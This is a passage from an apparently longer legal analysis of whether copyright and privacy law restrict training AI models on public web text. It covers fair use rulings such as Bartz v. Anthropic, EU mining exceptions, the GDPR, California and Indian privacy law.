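American copyright law protects a work's expression if it shows even a spark of creativity. The facts and ideas in the work stay free, as Lemley and Casey stress. If a forum reply explains that low pressure can stop a boiler from firing, nobody owns that fact, but the writer may own her wording if she had real choices about it. If there are only one or two sensible ways to state the point, courts treat the wording as merged with the idea and protect neither.

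A copyright owner's rights cover particular acts, chiefly copying, adapting, distributing, and publicly performing or displaying the work. Training can involve copying at several points: when the developer stores a page, perhaps when the model memorizes part of it, and when the model outputs that part to a user. A court can allow the developer to store the page but still forbid the output.

### The four fair use factors

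Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act of 1976. The statute tells judges to consider four factors together:

- The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. A parody usually is, and a pirated copy isn't.
- The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than price lists, and unpublished work gets more than published work.
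- How much the user took, in proportion to the whole. Taking everything counts against the user, though less so if the new purpose requires it.
- The effect on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The party claiming fair use has to prove it. The fair use factors do not include whether the author would have agreed, so a book reviewer may quote a novel even if the novelist objects.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

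The only American appeals court ruling on AI training so far concerns a search engine that the start-up Ross Intelligence designed to answer lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and a contractor called LegalEase then wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross.

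Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. Ross's program learned from these pairs which passages answer which questions. It did not show users the headnotes. ROSS Intelligence (2025) told the appeals court that it had used only 0.076 percent of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes, which comes to about 21,000.

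Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025. He had planned to leave the question to a jury but changed his mind shortly before trial. One of Ross's experts had identified 2,830 headnotes that were more similar to the memo questions than the opinions were. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could deny that 2,243 of those headnotes had been copied.

The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." The court found the headnotes original because editors had chosen what to include and how to word it. Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw, advertised against it and won over some of its customers. The opinion treated training as an intermediate step that made the use "minimally transformative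 at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's program was not generative, since it returned only passages that judges had already written. A court could therefore treat a chatbot differently. A chatbot's purpose differs more from that of any one source than Ross's did from Westlaw's, which helps the developer. But a chatbot can also write new text that competes with its sources, which Ross's program could not do.

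Some supporters of open access to knowledge have criticised the ruling. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, since a headnote has to state a point of law accurately and there are few ways to do that. The objection also matters for ordinary posts, because if a summary of one sentence from a public court opinion is original enough for copyright, then so are many short factual replies on forums.

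### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that the training of generative models in the cases before them was fair use, but their reasons conflict.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup allowed the training, calling it "exceedingly transformative." The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. Alsup compared their complaint about competition from new AI-written works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also allowed the scanning, because Anthropic had bought the books and only changed their format.

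The judge did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those copies as a permanent general collection, including books it might never train on, and he ruled that a later fair use could not justify pirating books it could have bought. That left a claim for trial on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, run from $750 to $150,000 per work. With roughly 482,000 books in the class, total damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

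Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the court gave final approval in July 2026 and the settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning. The settlement also produced no ruling that training needs permission, although people often cite it as if it did.

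In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. The models could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the books, even when prompted to recite them. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was transformative, but thought Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren learning to write missed the point. He reasoned that a model can produce far more books in a day than a person can write in a lifetime, and that this cheap competition could crowd out new romance or spy novelists.

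Under this theory, called market dilution, the new works compete without copying anyone's sentences. Chhabria expected it to make training unlawful in many cases. But the authors had offered hardly any evidence of it, and Meta had offered evidence of no effect on sales, so he ruled for Meta. He wrote that the thirteen plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and that his decision covered only them. The authors sought an appeal in 2026.

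Chhabria also treated piracy differently. He judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training, and left for later a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

| Factor | Ross (trial court) | Bartz, training copies | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Thomson Reuters | For Anthropic | For Meta |
| Nature of the work | For Ross | For the authors | For the authors |
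| Amount taken | For Ross | For Anthropic | For Meta |
| Market effect | For Thomson Reuters | For Anthropic | For Meta, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Fair |

In all three cases, the judge's view of the purpose and the market decided the outcome. The other two factors did not change it, whichever side they favoured, and the nature of the work favoured the losing side each time.

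### When the chance to sell permission counts as harm

Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports three harms that Thomson Reuters attributed to Ross. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had offered a substitute for Westlaw, weakened Thomson Reuters's exclusive use of the headnotes to train its own tools, and damaged a potential market for licensing the headnotes as training data. The last argument could apply to almost any developer, even one whose product doesn't compete with the copyright holder's.

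Counting a lost licence fee as market harm is circular, because an unlicensed copy deprives the owner of a fee only if she was entitled to one, and that is what the court is trying to decide. If judges always counted the lost fee as harm, the fourth fair use factor would always favour the owner, and fair use would shrink whenever someone began selling licences.

American courts have faced this circularity for decades. In 1994 the appeals court in New York considered whether scientists at the oil company Texaco could photocopy journal articles without paying. It counted lost fees only from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and found such a market because publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences. This test reduces the circularity by looking at what people actually buy and sell, but some remains because a buyer may pay for a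 licence only because he fears a lawsuit.

Judges disagree on whether lost fees for AI training count against fair use. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count them, Chhabria explicitly to avoid circular reasoning. Bibas did count them, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough." Sag (2025), a copyright scholar, criticizes this line and the rest of the opinion in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. He thinks Bibas confused the first fair use factor with the fourth by letting Ross's status as a competitor decide whether its use was transformative.

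The Third Circuit found, in a passage Mills quotes, that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing." It relied partly on Thomson Reuters having trained its own products on the headnotes, and held that a market could exist even though the company had not licensed them to outsiders. This is a generous reading of "likely to develop," because it lets a company that refuses to license its work still rely on a potential market for licences.

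In May 2025, the United States Copyright Office issued a pre-publication report on generative AI training, in which it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The Office said that lost licence fees should count against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to be feasible, but not where the obstacles are too great. It also endorsed the theory of market dilution, while acknowledging that this was new legal territory, and advised Congress to let voluntary licensing develop before intervening. Courts may follow the report but don't have to.

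The middle position gives the strongest claim to whoever can already negotiate a license. That includes a publisher with a rights department or a platform with a billion posts, but rarely someone who posts an occasional reply. Reddit, for example, sold Google access to its users' posts in 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year. Its users own what they wrote, but the deal is evidence of a market in which Reddit is the seller.

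### The case in New York

The next large ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is overseeing about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers say that unlicensed copying produced competing products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November.

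OpenAI has quoted 20 of the briefs in its support, including one from the United States government. Several of the briefs attack the idea of market dilution. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Stein must follow the New York appeals court, not the Third Circuit in Philadelphia. The New York court decided the Texaco case and later, in 2015, allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search index, so each side has a binding precedent to rely on. Unlike the Kadrey authors, the publishers can also point to copying in the output, since the *Times* alleged from the start that OpenAI's models recited its articles. New suits keep arriving, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight in that month alone.

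### The European mining exceptions

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. It has two exceptions for the copying this requires, both limited to works the miner can lawfully access.

Article 3 covers universities, other research organizations, and institutions such as libraries and archives when they mine text and data for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out of it, and contract terms that try to exclude it are unenforceable.

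Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, for any purpose. Copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights in an appropriate manner, which for online material means a machine-readable one. If an owner has opted out, a developer needs a licence; otherwise, the developer may copy the work and keep the copies for as long as mining requires. Failing to opt out therefore has a legal effect in Europe that it lacks in the United States, where an opt-out may influence a judge but no statute makes it decisive.

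Legislators wrote these rules before chatbots became common, and writers' groups have argued that legislators never meant mining to include training a model to write. The AI Act of 2024 largely settled the point as a matter of policy. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations with state-of-the-art technology. They must also publish a summary of their training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The duties bind anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever the training took place, according to the Act's preamble.

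The summary follows a European Commission template, under which large providers list the top 10 percent of web domains by volume scraped. The designer could use it to learn that a developer had scraped the image-sharing site, but not whether her résumé was among the scraped pages.

A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, tested the exceptions by suing LAION over a picture in its list. LAION had downloaded a preview from his agency's website to check that the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated programs. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, and suggested in passing that a plain-language reservation might count as machine-readable, since software can now understand it.

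The appeals court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but disagreed on that point. It held that the general exception applied too, because nobody had shown that software could have interpreted such a notice when LAION copied the picture in 2021. The refusal therefore had no legal effect, even though any person could read it. Later notices could still count under this reasoning, because programs that can read a site's terms are now common.

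### Munich, London and Luxembourg

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI answered that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. It held that a model which reproduces lyrics on request contains a copy of them, even if only as probabilities spread across its parameters. The court found that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyze a dataset, but not a memorized song, which is more than information about patterns. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the users' prompts had been simple. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was not final when issued.

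A week earlier in London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had reached a different conclusion about models in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The picture agency Getty said Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. British law has no general mining exception for commercial use, so Getty's training claim might have been strong. Getty dropped it during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

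Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an infringing copy, the model itself. Smith held that an article is an infringing copy only if it contains, or once contained, a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's parameters never contained one. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about early versions that had generated its watermark. Smith later allowed Getty to take the import question to the Court of Appeal.

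These rulings conflict less than headlines suggested, because Getty did not claim that the model's parameters stored its pictures, while GEMA could show lyrics in the model's output. Whether a model contains a work is a factual question that extraction studies also try to answer, and the answer can differ from one song to the next. A plaintiff whose reply appears only once on the web would usually be unable to show the Munich court that the model reproduces it.

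The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose interpretations bind courts throughout the EU, received its first case about generative AI in April 2025. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued over an answer from Google's chatbot about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, which drew on an article on one of the publisher's sites. The Hungarian court asked whether such an answer communicates the article to the public, whether training counts as reproduction, whether the Article 4 exception covers it, and whether the provider is liable for output that a user prompts. If Article 4 covers training, the opt-out would be the main legal protection for European authors against commercial training; otherwise, developers would need licences even from authors who never objected.

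### What the rules mean for a forum reply or a résumé

Suppose a company trains a language model on the boiler reply and the designer's résumé, and an American judge applies the four factors. The company's purpose has little to do with fixing one boiler or getting one person hired. The reply is factual and already public, and so is most of the résumé. The company copied both in full, but learning from text seems to require that. The reply had no market, and training on the résumé won't lose the designer any work, though a model that can design could take some of it. The company would very likely win under the reasoning in either San Francisco case.

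Pirated sources make this less certain. The stranger who copied the résumé had no right to post it, so the company's copy also came from an infringing upload. Alsup's objection to piracy applies less clearly here, because Anthropic knew it was using pirate libraries, while a company crawling billions of pages probably wouldn't know that the stranger's page was infringing. He also relied on the fact that Anthropic could have bought the books, whereas nobody was selling the résumé. The European condition of lawful access raises the same difficulty, though the directive's preamble treats material freely available online as lawfully accessible.

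Some writers did give permission, on conditions. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange publish their contributors' text under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse if the reuser credits the source and shares adaptations on the same terms. Chatbots generally don't credit the writers of their training text. But a company needs a licence only for acts that the law would otherwise forbid, so it can ignore these conditions if the training is fair use or if Article 4 covers it.

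### Who can enforce a copyright

Millions of people own copyrights they have no practical way to enforce. An American author must register a work with the Copyright Office before suing over it. To get statutory damages or legal fees, she generally must have registered before the infringement began, or within three months of first publishing the work. Foreign authors can sue without registering, but the same registration deadlines apply if they want statutory damages.

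Registration is manageable for professionals. The Copyright Office lets photographers register up to 750 pictures with one application, and writers can register up to 50 short online texts together if each has at least 50 words. The boiler reply might be too short to qualify, and hardly anyone pays a fee to register advice they gave a stranger.

An author who did not register her work in time has to prove her loss or the company's profit from her work. Reddit's $60 million-a-year deal with Google suggests a loss of roughly a third of a cent per post or comment each year, since Reddit had about 17 billion of them at the time. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal that opened in 2022, can award up to $7,500 for a work registered late, but a company can decline to take part.

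Joining a class action avoids the cost of suing alone, but a court must be able to identify the class members. The Bartz class covered books in the pirate libraries that had a standard book number and were registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. These conditions made it possible to list the works and find their owners. About 482,000 books qualified, out of more than seven million pirated copies, though many of the copies were duplicates. Self-published novelists who never registered their books got nothing, as did most foreign authors.

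No such list exists for forum replies. Posters use pseudonyms, delete their accounts and die, and their replies often quote one another. Plaintiffs suing as a class of everyone who ever posted would also have to show that the fair use question had the same answer for a poem as for a shopping list.

### People who wrote nothing

The designer has a copyright, even if she can't afford to enforce it, and her friend has one in the portrait. The former manager has none, because a name and a phone number are facts and he didn't write them down.

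Lapine's case is starker because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it or to that person's employer, not to the person pictured. If the surgeon owned the copyright in the pictures he took of her in 2013, it belongs to his heirs until the end of 2088, seventy years after his death. Copyright law would let them license the pictures to a developer over her objection, and demand the removal of a copy she wanted to keep. Her protection against the licensing would come from medical confidentiality, which is a separate body of law.

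Copyright occasionally protects such people when a company's interests happen to match theirs, as when OkCupid's complaint got its users' profiles taken down. When those interests differ, a company may sell its users' posts, as Reddit did.

### Copyright as a substitute for consent

There is still a respectable argument for relying on copyright. It already exists in nearly every country, protects amateurs as well as professionals, and starts from the rule that copying requires permission. It has forced at least one developer to pay $1.5 billion and destroy files, which no ethics board has done. Because owners can assign their rights, copyright suits collective bodies of the kind discussed earlier, and a music-licensing organization won in Munich on behalf of songwriters who could not have sued alone. In Europe, copyright already gives legal force to a refusal. Anyone designing a consent system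 from nothing would probably take years to win anything comparable.

Copyright law is a weak guide to consent because courts rarely consider whether the author understood the use or objects to it. They decide whether the use takes something of value from the copyright owner, and whether the public gains enough to excuse that. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a second-hand copy of a memoir, cut it up and train on it even if the author publicly objects. If her publisher owned the rights, it could give permission without her, and her own agreement would have no legal effect.

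Copyright law also does not separate harmless uses from harmful ones by the standards that matter to most people in the data. A language model that learned general patterns from the résumé and a program that used it to rank applicants would both start by making the same copy. If anything, a judge might view the ranking program more favorably, since it produces no text or pictures that compete with the designer's. Copyright law treats patterns, inferences and predicted traits as facts or ideas, which it does not protect, so it does not address any part of Viljoen's concern about Adam and Ben.

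A finding of fair use doesn't settle whether training is ethical, just as a lawful biography can still be a betrayal, though developers who favour open learning sometimes argue that it does. Critics make the opposite mistake just as often when they treat every unlicensed copy as a violation of the person who made the work. Copyright seems to deserve a fairly modest role. Illustrators, novelists and journalists have a stake mainly in controlling their work and the income from it, so a licence or a legally enforceable reservation of rights comes close to the permission they want. But a copyright owner's permission doesn't address the complaint of someone who objects to a stranger's model holding her phone number or face, even if she is the owner.

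## Whether privacy law allows public personal data to be reused

The graphic designer's former manager has no copyright in his name or phone number. He may still have rights under privacy law, which protects the people whom data is about, regardless of who wrote it or put it online. Privacy laws differ on whether people lose that protection once the information is public. European law has no general exception for public data. California's main privacy law excludes most of it, and India's excludes whatever people have made public themselves.

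Suppose a large AI company wants to train a language model on the stranger's copy of the designer's résumé. The table shows what the company would need if the designer and the manager lived in Berlin, Los Angeles or Mumbai and the company did business there.

| Where they live | Her work history | Her religion, if the résumé mentions it | His phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | A legal basis, in practice legitimate interests | The same, plus evidence that she made it public herself | The same as for her work history, but harder to justify |
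| Los Angeles | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Mumbai | Nothing | Nothing | His consent |

### How European law treats a public résumé

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including public information. It exempts some activities, such as keeping a private address book. Downloading the résumé, storing it and training on it all count as processing, and an organization needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. These are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, a public task, and the organization's legitimate interests. A company that has never dealt with the designer can realistically rely only on legitimate interests.

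The GDPR also restricts new uses. Under its rule of purpose limitation, an organization must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it later in a way that is incompatible with them. Suppose the portfolio site where the designer posted her résumé in 2016 now wants to train a model on its users' pages. Unless it gets their consent, it has to consider:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
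- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, including whether it is sensitive;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encrypting the data or replacing names with codes.

A tool that helps users word their résumés might pass this test, because it serves the purpose they joined the site for. A tool that ranks applicants for employers would probably fail, since it could lead to the site's own users being turned down for jobs. The GDPR presumes that scientific research with proper safeguards is compatible with the original purpose, so a university laboratory would pass more easily than the maker of either tool.

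On the usual reading, an outside company that scrapes the résumé does not have to pass the compatibility test, because it collects the data for training from the start. Purpose limitation therefore restrains the site the designer chose more than a company she has never heard of. The company still has to pass the legitimate interests test, which takes her expectations into account.

### The test for legitimate interests

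In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this test applies to AI. A company first names an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The Board accepts developing a chatbot to assist users as an example, so most developers should meet this requirement easily.

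The company must then show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to reach its goal. If it could easily have removed the manager's phone number, it would struggle to show that it needed the number, even if it could justify using the rest of the page.

Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. This depends partly on what those people can reasonably expect. The Board lists several relevant factors, including whether the data was public, whether the person has any relationship with the company, what privacy settings the source offered, and whether the person knows the data is online. The designer knew her résumé was public, which helps the company, but the manager may not know that his number is on an image-sharing site.

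A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add protections that the law doesn't already require. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, a law firm's summary, mentions replacing identifying details, leaving out certain categories of data, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset. This makes the test flexible but hard to predict, since a regulator may disagree, years after training, with how the company struck the balance.

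### Sensitive data that someone has made public

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, including information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and ethnic origin. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public." If the designer mentioned her religion on an open portfolio page, the exception probably covers that information. It plainly does not cover the medical photographs of the artist Lapine that turned up in LAION-5B, because someone else put them online.

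The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the exception narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the exception applies only if people have clearly chosen, for example through a site's settings, to show the information to an unlimited number of people. A 2024 case involved Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who founded noyb, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that even if he had made that fact public, this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation from elsewhere.

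The 2023 judgment creates a much larger problem for developers. The court held that if an organization collects sensitive and ordinary data without separating them, the prohibition applies as soon as the collection contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. Any large scrape will contain such an item, such as a remark about a neighbour's illness. Read literally, the judgment would make it unlawful to build almost any web-scale dataset that includes Europeans' data. Regulators and at least one court have looked for ways to avoid that result.

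### The rights to object and to erasure

When a company relies on legitimate interests, people may object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The designer, for example, could say that a violent former husband is looking for her. The company would then have to stop processing her data unless it could show compelling reasons that outweigh hers. If it were using her data for direct marketing, she could object without giving a reason, and it would have to stop.

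If her objection succeeds, or if the processing was unlawful, she can also have the data erased, with exceptions such as free expression and some research. Erasing an entry from a dataset is easy, but whether a company can remove what a model has already learned from that entry is a separate technical question.

These rights help only people who know that a company has their data. The GDPR normally requires an organization that gets data from elsewhere to tell the people concerned, but it can publish a general notice instead if contacting them would take disproportionate effort. Scrapers rely on this exemption, so in practice the designer would have to read the privacy pages of companies she has never dealt with to find out.

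The GDPR also protects people who live outside Europe if the organization handling their data is based in Europe. LAION is based in Germany, so Lapine, a Californian, could probably have invoked the law against it, although LAION's removal form was meant for European citizens.

### Anonymous models and unlawful training

Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large American technology companies in the EU, requested the EDPB's 2024 opinion partly to learn whether a trained model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that summer that language models do not store any. The Board disagreed with such a general rule. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether by attacking the model or just asking it questions. Regulators must decide this case by case, considering all the methods people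 are reasonably likely to use.

This standard is hard to meet, since even the small open model that Maricato tested sometimes repeated contact details from its training data. A company that removed contact details before training would have a much better claim to anonymity.

Whether a trained model still holds personal data matters most when the training was unlawful. If it does, the violation may make it unlawful to run the model, and another company that wants to use it should check how the developer got the data. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. A developer could therefore break the law during training and afterwards offer a lawful product. Regulators can still fine the developer for the training and order it to delete the dataset or even the model, which limits the incentive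 to do this.

In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, the EDPB notes that people are often unaware of scraping, which poses particular risks to their rights. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), the Board does not treat incidental collection of sensitive data as automatically unlawful if the developer has safeguards before, during and after training. Published lists of scraped sites, filters, opt-out tools and measures against memorization improve a developer's chances of passing the balancing test.

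This is a practical compromise, but it is in tension with the court's 2023 judgment, which did not allow safeguards to substitute for an exception. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the Board with admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected and that a model cannot easily unlearn it. The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

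### Meta in Cologne

In May 2025 a consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest, that training needs large amounts of data which Meta could not reliably anonymize in full, and that no less intrusive method would work as well.

In the balancing test, the court gave weight to Meta's precautions. Meta would use only posts that search engines could also find, and would remove identifiers such as names, e-mail addresses and postal addresses. Users could object through a form or set their posts to private. The court accepted that the data might still include sensitive information and information about children and other third parties, but did not think this outweighed Meta's interest.

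For sensitive data about people who had not published it themselves, the court drew on European case law on search engines. On its reading, the prohibition applies only once the person concerned asks to have the data left out. This solves the developer's problem by relying on requests from people who may not know about the data, such as the designer's manager, who could not ask for the removal of a Facebook post he had never seen.

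The court examined the case only provisionally because the proceedings were urgent, and other European courts need not follow its ruling. The ruling also fits Meta better than a company that scrapes strangers' pages. Meta could notify its users, though many did not remember the notice, and they could object through their existing accounts.

### OpenAI in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding information about how it uses data, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check at sign-up.

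In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that the company had trained on personal data before identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent with people, and had failed to report a data breach. The Garante did not settle whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and passed that question to Ireland, where OpenAI had since set up its European headquarters.

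OpenAI appealed the fine, the best-known European penalty for training a chatbot, as disproportionate. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The temporary ban, however, led OpenAI to give people a notice and a way to object.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It included a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would have confirmed that companies may use legitimate interests as the legal basis for developing and operating AI.

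National governments, which amend the Commission's proposals in the Council of the EU, changed their minds about this article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they had explicitly opposed it. A later compromise mentioned legitimate interests only in a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), business groups complained that this left companies without the certainty they needed. On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed on a text that restored the provision as Article 88bis.

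KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the agreed text, explains that the balancing test would remain and that people could object whichever legal basis a company used. Training data could contain sensitive data only if the company had not set out to collect it. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. These rules would resolve most of the conflict with the 2023 judgment. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) suggests that the EDPB's draft guidelines may show what the required safeguards should look like.

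In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), noyb argues that the article would make processing for AI automatically lawful. That seems overstated if, as KIberblick reports, the balancing test remains. But noyb is right that the safeguards mostly repeat duties companies already have. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the governments refer to the existing right, which requires a person to give grounds. That is worse for someone like the designer, who may have no reason beyond not wanting to be included.

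The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned against this. The governments kept the definition but added an article on data in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A developer that bought forum posts without usernames might claim this exemption, but the claim would be doubtful, since Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify most of the Hacker News users it was tested on without their names.

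None of this is law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the European Parliament has not agreed its position and that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' text. Parliament and the governments can start negotiating only after Parliament agrees its position.

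### California's exclusion for public information

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have their own, and most of these laws exclude publicly available information. The best known, the California Consumer Privacy Act, covers for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it would not apply to Common Crawl or a university laboratory.

Under the California law, information is public if it comes lawfully from government records, or if a business reasonably believes that the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it available to everyone. The designer's résumé fits the second description, including any mention of her religion. The law also doesn't protect information that a person disclosed to someone without restricting it to a specific audience, if the recipient then made it available. The manager gave the designer his number so that employers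 could call him. Unless that counts as restricting the audience, the law doesn't protect his number either.

Lapine's case looks stronger because she had restricted her photographs to her surgeon's file. But individuals can sue under this law only over certain data breaches, and the state attorney general and a state privacy agency enforce the rest. The right to deletion also covers only information that a business collected from the person, not information it scraped from someone else's website.

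The law does recognize two problems that AI raises. A business that measures a face without the person's knowledge cannot treat the measurements as public information, even if the photograph was public. This is almost exactly Orrù's distinction between data and the information people extract from it. Since 2025, the law has also specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. That change does little to help the designer, because information that was public before training is still excluded afterwards.

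Hong and colleagues, who found the résumés in CommonPool, argue that lawmakers should redefine "publicly available" so that it no longer covers indiscriminate scraping. One modest change would be to ask, as India does, whether the person the information describes made it public.

### India's exemption and its closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that people have made public about themselves. The Act gives the example of a woman who shares personal data on social media while blogging her views. The Act also exempts personal data that someone else was legally required to publish. Most of its obligations take effect in May 2027, under rules that the government issued in November 2025.

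Once they do, a company will be able to train on everything the designer wrote about herself, including her religion, without needing a legal basis. It could presumably train on the stranger's copy too, though the Act does not specify whether data stays exempt after the person takes it down.

The Act does protect the manager's number, because he didn't publish it and nobody had a legal duty to do so. A company therefore needs his consent to process it unless the processing falls under a closed list of "legitimate uses." These include using data for the specified purpose for which a person voluntarily gave it, as well as processing for government benefits, legal obligations, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and certain employment matters. The list has no general clause for a company's legitimate interests, and nothing on it fits training a commercial model. However, the Act exempts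 research and statistics that meet official standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular people, so a laboratory might not need consent.

Indian law thus protects the designer less than the GDPR does, and the manager more. It follows the argument from publication closely, since only people who published something lose their rights. The exemption is hard to apply in practice because it depends on whether the person named on a page put the information there, which a scraper with a billion pages can't easily tell.

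### American lawsuits over scraping

Americans have also sued AI companies under older laws on privacy, computer access and unfair competition. In 2023 plaintiffs filed two proposed class actions against OpenAI for scraping the personal data of millions of people. The first group withdrew its case within months. In May 2024 Judge Chhabria dismissed the second because the complaint was so long and full of distracting material that he could hardly assess the claims. He allowed the plaintiffs to try again, but they did not. A similar complaint against Google met the same objection a few weeks later, and the plaintiffs limited their next version to copyright.

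These cases ended without a ruling on whether scraping public posts for training violates privacy. Future plaintiffs would face serious obstacles. Most American privacy claims require a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is hard to argue for a public post. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, people who sue for damages in federal court have also had to show concrete harm, and few can trace harm to one model.

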